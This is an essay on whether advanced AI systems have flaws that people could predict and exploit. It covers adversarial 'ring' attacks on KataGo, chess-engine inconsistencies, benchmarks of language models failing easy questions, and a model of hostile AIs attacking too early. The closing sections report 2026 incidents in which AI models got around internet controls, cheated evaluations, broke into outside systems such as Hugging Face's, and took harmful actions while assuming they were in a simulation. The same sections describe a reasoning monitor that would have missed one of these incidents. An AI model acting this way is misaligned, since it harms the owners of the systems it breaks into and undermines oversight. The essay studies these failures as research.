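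Rings are rare in self-play, and Wu thinks the network judges them using patterns it learned from ordinary groups. He adds that nobody is entirely sure why neural networks make this mistake. People often find such shapes confusing too, but most understand them soon after someone explains the idea.

KataGo's developer gave another reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later attempts to repair the program. Rings vary in size, number of liberties, the kind of eye they contain, and whether they have another ring inside. Just ten such features with three possibilities each would produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, kinds of ring. A person who understands the idea can apply it to most of them, but the network may learn to evaluate one kind correctly and still get another wrong.

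### Two stones that should change nothing

Lan and colleagues looked for mistakes in single positions instead of whole games. They took positions from games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, had played against itself, and added one or two stones that didn't change who was winning, such as a stone deep inside territory that one player already controlled. They used a program with more search to confirm that the addition was harmless, then checked whether KataGo now chose a bad move.

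In 58 per cent of the games, adding two such stones made KataGo play a losing move, even with 50 rounds of search. Amateur players who examined the examples agreed in 90 per cent of cases that KataGo's move was obviously inferior. In one example, KataGo could have captured a large white group but saved four of its own stones instead.

The 58 per cent is the share of games in which an automated search found at least one altered position that made KataGo blunder, not the rate at which it blunders in normal play. Suppose such a search could try 1,000 alterations of a game, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a blunder. It would succeed in about 63 per cent of games (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), even though the program handled 99.9 per cent of the positions correctly.

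Fifty rounds is also a small amount of search, and the attack generally became harder with more search. An opponent couldn't easily use these positions in a real game either, because one of the two added stones belongs to KataGo. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win.

### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against it, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games against the retrained KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

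Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. They attacked newer KataGo networks that had been trained on many more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which they used one program to search for a successful attack, then trained KataGo against it. Finally, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual design combines information from neighbouring points first, which some people suspected caused the problem.

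For each repair, they trained a new adversary that beat it with some form of ring:

| Repaired program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer's defeat is good evidence that KataGo's type of network was not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, which gives a program little incentive to explore strategies it would never use. This is a problem for the argument that competition removes exploitable mistakes. KataGo's training opponent was equally strong and played to win, but it had the same blind spot.

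The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo nearly always beat the adversaries it had already played. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the repaired program, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Training the more successful adversary in the table took 26 per cent. To a human, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to defend against.

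Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of blunder, involving Go's rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position. Their "gift" adversary arranged the stones so that this rule would apply. KataGo then gave away two stones as if it could capture one back, which the rule prohibited. The adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, although more search protected KataGo from this attack better than from rings. In the comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer reported that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule was in force. The rule almost never affects a game, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it.

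People can't exploit every such flaw easily. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, includes a game in which Pelrine used the gift attack successfully, but KataGo was limited to one visit per move. When KataGo searches more, the attack requires more precision and becomes difficult for people to learn.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried another repair, a network that mixed the two types. They tested it on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, and the attack's estimated chance of success fell from 70 to 24 per cent. But these games were records of an old attack, and in experiments by Tseng and colleagues, repairs that worked against an old adversary failed once a new one had time to train.

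### Go in 2026

Volunteers are still training KataGo, which gained strong new networks in March and April 2026. It has since adopted transformers too, and *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports that it misreads complicated fights less often. The earlier transformer's defeat is some reason to doubt that this change alone will fix the problem with rings. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem "still unsolved" because some unusual combination of features will still fool it.

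The Go professional Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, once called it perfect. In August 2026 he said that people could now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report. In his account, the player makes messy moves, the program follows along, and its position slowly collapses, even if the program started with nine extra stones. Ke Jie said the method came from people who had set very weak AIs against strong ones. He believed he would have won in 2017 if he had known about it.

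A month earlier, the top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo had beaten KataGo without any such trick. He lost the first of three games but won the other two, the last by 11.5 points (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's account of the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He won the second game by protecting his lead. KataGo started so far behind that it could have lost without missing anything obvious, so the match shows that its advantage over people has limits but not that it has a blind spot.

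The newspaper also observed that when an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent almost always assumes that it has an answer. Strong players therefore avoid fighting it. You would treat an agent that is efficient relative to you the same way, and against KataGo this is usually wise. But a player who always avoided fights would not attack the undefended ring either.

### Chess engines that contradict themselves

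If an engine plays better than every human, people may struggle to prove that a particular move is a mistake. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, got around this by giving a chess engine two positions that must have the same value. For example, if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who should win. If the engine evaluates the two versions differently, at least one evaluation must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

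They tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with search much as KataGo does. It scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched did not:

| Check | Differed by more than 0.1 | Differed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move the engine recommends | 2.6% | 0.03% |
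| Playing the only legal move | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides' positions | 0.07% | less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but in the worst examples that Fluri and colleagues show, rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69 per cent. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now force checkmate.

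More search reduced failures, but slowly. Eight times as much search made them between 3 and 6.6 times rarer. If that trend continued, making them a thousand times rarer would take between about 2,000 and 480,000 times as much search. A program that deliberately looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random testing did.

A novice can understand these checks but usually can't use them to choose a better move. Suppose Leela gives you an 80 per cent chance of winning in one position and 30 per cent in its mirror image. You might sensibly guess that the first figure is too high and the second too low, but you still wouldn't know what to play. You would also have found the error by running Leela twice, and its developers could program it to do that itself. KataGo already averages its network's output over rotated and reflected boards by default.

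### Fortresses

Chess engines have also had trouble with fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can't win but can keep the opponent out forever. A person may see that there is no way through, but an engine that mainly searches ahead may rate the stronger side as winning because that side still has its extra pieces however far the engine searches.

In a computer tournament, Leela reached a losing position against Stockfish but drew by building a fortress. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) report in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that Stockfish scored one position from this game at +7 after examining 11 billion positions. Its score stayed above +3, which normally means a better than 99 per cent chance of winning, for more than 100 moves. A transformer that Monroe and Chalmers trained put the chance of a draw at 76 per cent without any search, and it picked the only move that held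 the position.

Once Leela had completed the fortress, Stockfish had no winning move. Its evaluation was badly wrong, but the mistake that affected the result must have come earlier, when it allowed Leela to build the fortress. An engine can therefore be epistemically inefficient in a position even when no one could choose better moves there.

Stockfish misjudges only some fortresses. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tested it on variations of a fortress puzzle named after the physicist Roger Penrose. Stockfish seemed to do better on positions with fewer lines to calculate, and worse when the answer depended on recognising a pattern.

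Stronger engines have corrected some older errors of judgement. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) discusses two positions that Stockfish 8 misjudged in its match against AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess. Stockfish added a neural network in version 12, and the book calls the effect on its evaluations "quite remarkable". Modern versions still use a neural network but can misjudge a fortress, as the tournament game showed. Another superhuman program observing that game judged the position better, but a person relying on Stockfish alone might have had no warning.

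### How people found the flaws

KataGo's trouble with rings shows that a program can play Go at a superhuman level without being efficient relative to every human. A club player who knows about rings can foresee the mistake, create the position that causes it, and win. The same player should still trust KataGo's judgement over their own in almost any ordinary game. Like Bobby Fischer in titotal's example, KataGo could keep a serious flaw because the flaw hardly ever hurt its results in the games it trained on.

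Wang and colleagues found this flaw by training an adversary for the equivalent of about six years on a single graphics processor. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but the team knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. They also wrote several simple strategies by hand, and none worked well against the version of KataGo that couldn't pass early. Most ways of "playing dumb" lose, so one that wins is hard to think of.

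KataGo also doesn't learn during or between games, so an attacker who has captured one ring can try the same thing the next day. A human who had lost that way would start watching for rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an opponent is still learning to exploit it, which would remove much of this advantage. Keeping a program's code secret offers less protection, since people learned the attack on KataGo and then used it against FineArt.

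A more capable agent might attack a copy of itself and repair the weaknesses it found before anyone else could exploit them. The nine rounds of attack and repair were a small version of this, and KataGo was still vulnerable afterward. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a way to find varied attacks with less computing might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but they had not yet built such a program.

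## Language models that prove theorems and fail easy questions

Finding KataGo's trouble with rings took a specially trained program. Flaws in language models are much easier to find, because anyone can type in a simple question and share the silly answer. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. That same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) described a test in which language models were shown a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those at the front had no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and several models from different companies got it wrong.

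Researchers call it jaggedness when a system does hard tasks but fails ones that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google set out to measure how common such failures are, which a single picture of mugs doesn't show.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

The team started with public examples of AI blunders, many of them from social media, and worked out which basic abilities they involved, such as counting objects or following a sequence of moves. They then wrote new questions for each ability. Each question had to be easy to explain and require no special knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. They made several variants of each question by changing the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

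Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it. Because of this selection, the test doesn't measure how often models fail easy questions in ordinary use. The selection was less severe for the models in the final results, because 16 of the 18 came out after the team had finished collecting questions. But new models may share some of the older models' weaknesses, so the test is probably still harder for them than a random sample of easy questions would be.

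Each model answered every prompt six times, without search or any other tools. The five best were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. The main score, however, is the chance that a model will answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. If a model gets *c* of its six answers to a prompt right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

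*C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)*,

where *C(n, 4)* is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. This equals 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family score. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right therefore scores only a third for that family.

The five best models averaged 85.8 per cent on this stricter measure. The last two columns of the table show what they would have scored if their errors had been independent, first between all 16 answers and then only between the four prompts:

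| Model | One answer right | All 16 right | Expected if all answers were independent | Expected if only prompts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% | 84% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% | 77% |

If each answer were independent of the others, the five models would average about 60 per cent. They do much better because a model tends to get a given prompt right every time or wrong every time. The last column allows for this by taking each model's chance of answering one prompt correctly four times and raising it to the fourth power, which gives an average of 83 per cent, close to the real figure. So a model's failure on one prompt helps a lot in predicting how it will answer that prompt again, but very little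 in predicting how it will answer the other three in the family.

### What people get wrong

Kelly and colleagues also had four people answer each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. On the 136 questions in the final test, the people were right 90.8 per cent of the time, so the best models were more accurate than a typical person. That figure overstates the people's accuracy, because the team had removed every question that fewer than three of the four got right. Before that, their accuracy was 80.3 per cent. Nobody asked them to answer each family 16 times. If their errors were independent, someone who is right 90.8 per cent of the time would get all 16 answers right in only 21 per cent of families, although people's errors would no doubt cluster too.

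People and models did badly on different abilities. Logical deduction was the hardest for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest for people and among the hardest for models. Across the 19 abilities with enough questions to compare, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so people's own weak areas would have been a misleading guide to the models'.

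Some of the human mistakes would look as silly as the models' if an AI had made them. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty. Three of four also left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. By the standard of a reliable model, the people missed the obvious answer. We rarely make the comparison that way because test designers usually pick questions that people find easy. This test could not have included a question that every model found easy, however many people failed it.

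### From guessing to the human average

SimpleBench, an older test, shows how quickly models have improved on questions of this kind. It consists of multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs.

Picking options at random would score about 17 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17.8 per cent and the smaller GPT-4o mini only 10.7 per cent. Ignorance alone would produce a score near chance, so a score below chance means that something in the questions draws the model to particular wrong answers. These errors are predictable, because a person who sees the trap in a question can often say in advance which wrong option the model will choose.

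OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 41.7 per cent, and by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4 per cent. Claude Fable took the lead from Gemini 3.1 Pro in June 2026 with 81.9 per cent, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. That was still just below the average of 83.7 per cent for nine people. Claude Fable 5.1 has since scored 86.6 per cent, according to Tabbit.

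The model's final lead of 2.9 points is about six questions, and the nine people answered only some of the 213. A different nine might easily have come out ahead of the model or further behind. But a gap of 42 points has closed in about two years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models lack something common sense requires. It fits better with the idea that models had many separate weaknesses, which developers and better training have gradually removed. It is still unclear whether anyone could write a new set of trick questions for the latest models, as Kelly and colleagues did with some success.

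### Familiar words and stock answers

Your rental car is due back at an agency across the street. Should you walk or drive there? You have to drive, because you are returning the car. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, put 100 questions of this sort to eight models, five for each of 20 kinds of trap. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra time to reason, was right 80.3 per cent of the time, and it answered 74 per cent of the questions correctly on every run. GPT-4o was right 39.7 per cent of the time overall, and it answered none of the questions like the rental car one correctly.

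Such a question is a trap because of how language models learn. As Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, a training program repeatedly shows the model some text with the last word missing. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the program adjusts the model's numbers to make the correct word more likely. Suppose that 98 of every 100 texts about whether to walk or drive a short distance recommend walking. A model can predict these texts well by learning that short distances go with walking. To get the other two right, it must learn to detect that the errand is about the car, which takes more learning and improves its predictions much less.

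The same process explains why models do well on some questions that people find tricky. A familiar question still triggers a familiar answer, but here the answer is right. In Tang's test, models did best on questions about growth, averaging 95 per cent. In the classic example, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a pond on day 48. Many people say it covered half the pond on day 24, but the answer is day 47. Tang suggests that models have been trained on so many versions of the puzzle that they have learned the principle.

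Irrelevant details can also lead models to wrong answers. Mitchell describes a 2025 study in which researchers at Apple added such details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 190. Nearly every number matters in ordinary school problems, so a solver who has learned to use them all will be tempted to subtract the five. All the models tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

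Tang's test has weaknesses. He didn't try it on a group of people, so he is assuming that an average adult would answer each question within seconds. All eight models got the same three questions wrong every time. The models may share blind spots, or the questions may be badly written, and only a test on people would show which. The models also date from early 2026 or before. Among the newer models that Kelly and colleagues tested, only 8 per cent of wrong answers came from solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise.

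### A model that can't finish the easiest puzzle

Real language models learn from so much text that it's hard to trace a failure to its cause. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, therefore trained a tiny model only on a sliding-tile puzzle. The puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles in a four-by-four frame with one empty square, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order.

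Bhatia invented a language with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop. A sentence in this language begins with 16 symbols that describe the starting board. After that, each symbol names the next tile to slide, and the full stop means the puzzle is solved. Bhatia generated a million random boards and had a conventional program solve each one. Bhatia then trained the model to predict the next symbol in the resulting sentences, without telling it the rules or the aim of the puzzle.

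The trained model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards. It couldn't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and the model had seen a million. On nearly every board it played the same moves the conventional program would have played.

Bhatia next gave the model a board that was one move from completion. It made a few pointless moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the tiles were already in order and it only had to output a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

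The failure comes from the training boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million of them will most likely include none. The model had seen the puzzle's last move a million times, but always after a long series of other moves, never straight after the starting board. A person who can solve the puzzle knows what the finished board looks like and would stop on seeing it, whereas the model had learned which symbol usually comes next, which was enough to solve well-scrambled boards.

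This is a blind spot that a six-year-old could find. Anyone who knew how Bhatia had chosen the boards could have predicted the failure without knowing what goes on inside the model. The obvious repair is to add some nearly finished boards to the training data, but someone has to think of them first. KataGo had the same problem with rings, and so did the imaginary predictor that was excellent on average but useless after one rare opening.

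Developers train commercial models on a far wider range of subjects than Bhatia's model, then train them further on tasks such as mathematics and programming, so fewer easy cases fall outside their training data. Bhatia's toy model is proof that a system can be nearly perfect at hard cases and hopeless at easy ones, but we can't use it to estimate how many such gaps remain in a system with far broader training.

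### Why proofs can tolerate mistakes

Few tasks can be checked as thoroughly as a proof. Kruer, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls pure mathematics the best possible case for AI because a theorem's statement defines exactly what counts as success and a program can check every step. The title refers to an AI result on the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI published in September 2026. Such checks help AI prove famous theorems, even though this seems to require more reliability than counting mugs, since one wrong step ruins a proof.

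When a program checks every attempt, a model can fail many times and still succeed. Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some step only once in 1,000 tries. If it tries 5,000 times and the program throws out the failures, it has more than a 99 per cent chance of success. But a model working as an office assistant may have to get 100 easy steps right in a row, with nobody checking. If it gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, it will complete all 100 without a mistake only about 13 per cent of the time. An AI can therefore prove a theorem that no person could and still be worse than a careful clerk at a long routine job. Kelly and colleagues found the same contrast on a small scale. The best models almost always answered at least one of a family's 16 questions correctly, but often failed to answer all of them correctly.

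Kruer goes further, arguing that models do well only on tasks very close to those they were trained on, and that small changes to a task cause outright failure. Mitchell quotes a milder claim from Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, that these models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." *Humanity's First Exam* gives limited support to Kruer's stronger version. The best models answered the variants about as well as the original questions, and when they failed in a family of four prompts, they usually failed on one and got the other three right every time. But Kruer is thinking mainly of long jobs in offices and software firms, and the test contains only short questions.

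### Errors of sight

About 73 per cent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected came from misreading a picture. The models most often misjudged a position, a direction or a path, for example when following an arrow. The next most common mistake was miscounting, and in 173 of the 303 miscounts the model was off by only one or had only a single element wrong. The models also repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring.

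These shares are approximate because another language model sorted the errors into types, although a second model, from a different company, gave a figure of 72 per cent. They also depend on the choice of questions, since 58 per cent of the prompts came with a picture. A fairer comparison separates the two kinds of question. The nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83 to 97 per cent of the text-only families, but in 64 to 89 per cent of those with pictures.

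Extra reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon had more time to reason, its score in mathematics and similar tasks rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent, but its score in vision rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent. A likely reason is that a model can redo a sum many times, but if it has misread a picture, every later step relies on that misreading.

This weakness may be temporary. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right in 90.2 per cent of the vision families, while GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model from the same company, did so in 73.9 per cent. Someone who had studied only the earlier model and planned to rely on its poor vision would already have lost much of the advantage.

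### Whether better models fail less systematically

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more heavily trained language models were better overall but still not dependable on easy questions. They found no level of difficulty low enough for users to safely stop checking the answers. The newer models also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked sensible.

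Progress since then has been large but uneven. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the family score in *Humanity's First Exam* rose from 49.7 to 73.7 per cent. But a company's biggest model isn't always its most reliable. Gemini 4 Neon scored higher than the more powerful Gemini 4 Carbon, though the margins of error overlap. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because it refused to answer some harmless questions. Refusing leaves the user without an answer, but it isn't the same as getting an easy question wrong.

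*The Hot Mess of AI* tested whether bias (consistent errors) or variance (errors that differ from one try to the next) grows as models become more capable. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more their errors varied. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were about as inconsistent or more so. If this continues, a superintelligence's errors will be hardest to predict on long, difficult projects, where they would matter most.

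Results from Kelly and colleagues give a rough estimate of the chance that a model that gets an easy question wrong will also get it wrong on all of three more tries. The estimate is the share of prompts the model fails four times in a row divided by the share it fails on a single try. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, the chance is 16.4 ÷ 31.3, or about 52 per cent. For most of the others it is roughly 55 to 70 per cent, and for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best, it is more than 90 per cent.

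These results show no sign that errors on easy questions become less systematic as models improve, and the best model's remaining errors are the most systematic. This agrees with the findings on easy tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI*. But the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from only about a dozen prompts, so the next model could easily look different.

Repeated errors are harder for the developers to remove by running the model more times. If GPT-6.2 Astra answered a question several times and went with the majority, the wrong answer would usually win. Repeated errors are also predictable. Anyone who has seen the model fail one of these prompts can be fairly sure that it will fail the same prompt tomorrow, as long as OpenAI hasn't changed it.

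### Predicting which question a model will fail

It is much harder to predict a failure on a question the model has not yet answered. Knowing the type of question helps a little. GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of a perfect run on about one in ten families of vision questions, compared with about one in sixty for mathematics and similar tasks. But a prediction that it would fail a particular vision family would still usually be wrong.

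Judging how easy a question is doesn't help predict whether a model will fail it either. Models were right 93 per cent of the time on questions that three of the four people answered correctly, and 89 per cent on questions that all four did. Seeing a model fail a similar question is only weak evidence that it will fail this one, because most failures occur on one prompt in a family and not on its near-copies.

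Other models are a better guide than a human reader to which questions a model will fail. In one family of four spatial prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. On the other three prompts, the models gave 11 wrong answers in 324 tries. The team had checked the family by hand and found that all four prompts followed the same logic and had clear answers. A person comparing them would have had no reason to single out the difficult one, but could have found it in minutes by trying all four on a competitor's model.

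## Whether anyone could count on an advanced AI's mistakes

Someone who has found a prompt that GPT-6.2 Astra always fails can predict one of its mistakes, but can't do much with the prediction. To protect themselves from a hostile AI by exploiting its mistakes, people would need four things to be true:

1. The AI has flaws.
2. Somebody can name one of those flaws in advance.
3. The flaw affects something that matters in the conflict.
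4. The flaw is still there when people need it.

Each claim includes the ones above it and adds a condition, so it is harder to establish. Suppose you are 95 per cent sure that a future AI will have flaws. If it does, you have a 50 per cent chance of naming one, then a 20 per cent chance that it matters, and then a 30 per cent chance that it lasts. Your chance of naming a flaw you can use is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or just under 3 per cent. Being certain that the AI has flaws would raise this only to 3 per cent. Naming ten flaws instead of one would help much more if whether each mattered and lasted didn't depend on the others, but an AI that checked itself thoroughly might remove all ten.

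On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the first claim but reject the second. Most of their critics defend only the first, as do Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Titotal goes further and suggests that an AI built to make paperclips might be weak at geopolitics, which would matter if it tried to take over the world. Casper comes closest to defending all four claims, but he doubts that most of the flaws he describes would last in a system that creates new agents.

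The ring attack on KataGo met all four conditions. But the attackers could practise against a copy of the program, and KataGo could neither learn from its defeats nor refuse to play.

### Counting on some AI to move too soon

Titotal also makes an argument that doesn't depend on identifying a specific flaw. If many AIs are plotting against humanity, the most overconfident one will probably attack first and fail. The failed attack would be a warning shot, an event that alerts people to a danger without destroying them.

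In titotal's model, a thousand hostile AIs are secretly preparing to take over the world. Ten years of preparation would give an AI perhaps an 80 per cent chance of winning. Each AI separately estimates how long it needs. The estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds of the AIs are within two years of the right answer. But the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest estimate.

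The average date of the first attack is *10 − 2m* years, where *m* is the average of the highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. *m* is about 3.24 for a thousand AIs, 1.54 for ten, and 0.85 for three.

| Number of AIs | Average date of first attack | Chance that it comes at least 4 years early | Chance that no AI attacks early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | almost 100% | almost 0% |
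| 10 | 6.9 years | 21% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 7% | 12.5% |

In titotal's simulations, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years with a thousand AIs and 7.5 years with ten. These times are a little later than the averages because a few very early attacks pull the averages down. titotal thought that, with three AIs, a well-timed first attack was about as likely as one at least four years early, but it comes out nearly twice as likely when calculated.

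The model works for the same reason as the optimizer's curse. The estimates are right on average, but the one that triggers the first attack is far too low. An observer can therefore predict that the first attacker will be overconfident, even without knowing which AI it will be or what will cause its error.

This argument depends on the AIs making independent errors. Models trained on similar data may make similar errors, as when 15 of 18 language models failed the same spatial prompt. If three-quarters of the variance in the estimates came from an error that all thousand AIs shared, the first attack would come after 6.8 years on average instead of 3.5. If the errors were smaller, with a standard deviation of two months instead of two years, the first attack would come after about 9.5 years. The argument is therefore much stronger for early, unreliable AIs than for superintelligences that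 forecast well.

In another version of Titotal's simulation, developers release AIs over five years. During that time, the preparation an AI needs falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of the estimates falls from three years to one. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker had prepared for 7.6 years less than it needed to. A less capable AI had usually attacked before the more capable ones were released.

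Different assumptions can reverse the result. A well-prepared AI attacked first when titotal spread the releases over 50 years, made the first AIs need 100 years of preparation, and made the later ones both fast and accurate. The early AIs were overconfident, but they were still preparing when the better ones arrived. Cutting the initial preparation time to 70 years made the first attack premature again.

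### Reasons the warning might not come

An AI that improved itself extremely quickly might go from harmless to unbeatable before anyone could respond. Titotal accepts that this would defeat the argument but thinks such a leap is very unlikely. Even if one were possible, weaker AIs might attack before any AI could begin one.

The AIs might also agree to wait. Titotal doubts that thousands of very different AIs could do this, because the rational ones couldn't trust the irrational ones to keep the agreement. A group that tried to eliminate its reckless members might reveal the plot.

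A cautious AI could wait until it was almost certain of winning. Titotal answers that every AI would have to be this cautious, and that waiting is risky for the AI because people might discover the plot or a stronger rival might appear. An AI that expected to be replaced might even attack with a one-in-a-million chance of success if it valued winning highly enough.

But even imperfect caution weakens the argument. If each AI adds 6.2 years to its estimate, it can be 99.9 per cent sure of not attacking early. Among a thousand such AIs, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one will attack early, but the first attack now comes after 9.7 years on average, when the attacker is almost fully prepared. That attack might succeed, so it may not serve as a warning shot, which has to be an attack that fails.

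A clumsy early attack could also make people complacent. Titotal thinks this is a problem only if there are few attacks, because people could hardly ignore a series of increasingly serious ones. Kendiukhov is less confident, and argues in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* that humanity's response to the threat may be extremely incompetent.

### Models that broke into real systems

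Several events in 2026 partly tested this argument. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for help with the evaluation.

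The models did this partly because they guessed wrong about how they would be graded. Most of the agents (models working on a task by themselves) had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but many carried on for days because they believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the extra work did not improve their scores. An OpenAI employee could have told them this, but the agents may have had no easy way to find out. They also rarely gave up on hopeless tasks. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93 per cent came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

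Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one of them, Claude Mythos 5, took the year 2026 on the computers' clocks as proof that someone had staged the scene. Another model decided that it was using a replica of the entire internet. Anthropic later showed the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 one piece at a time, without the work that had led up to it, and they were much more likely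 to recognise that the system was real, which the original had missed.

But it may not have been a simple error. When Anthropic replayed the incident and made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 still took harmful actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a false belief had been the main cause, weakening that belief should have changed the behaviour more. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to behave as people intend. It now blames both biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

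These incidents also show how hard it would be to rely on such a flaw. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems before, but its tests before release did not show how serious they could be. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. The flaw was also becoming less common in newer models. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after correctly saying that they were in a simulation.

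The flaw also didn't make the model easier to stop. Anthropic tested a monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning to look for dangerous behaviour. The program would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, like the model, it accepted the argument that nothing was real.

### How people responded

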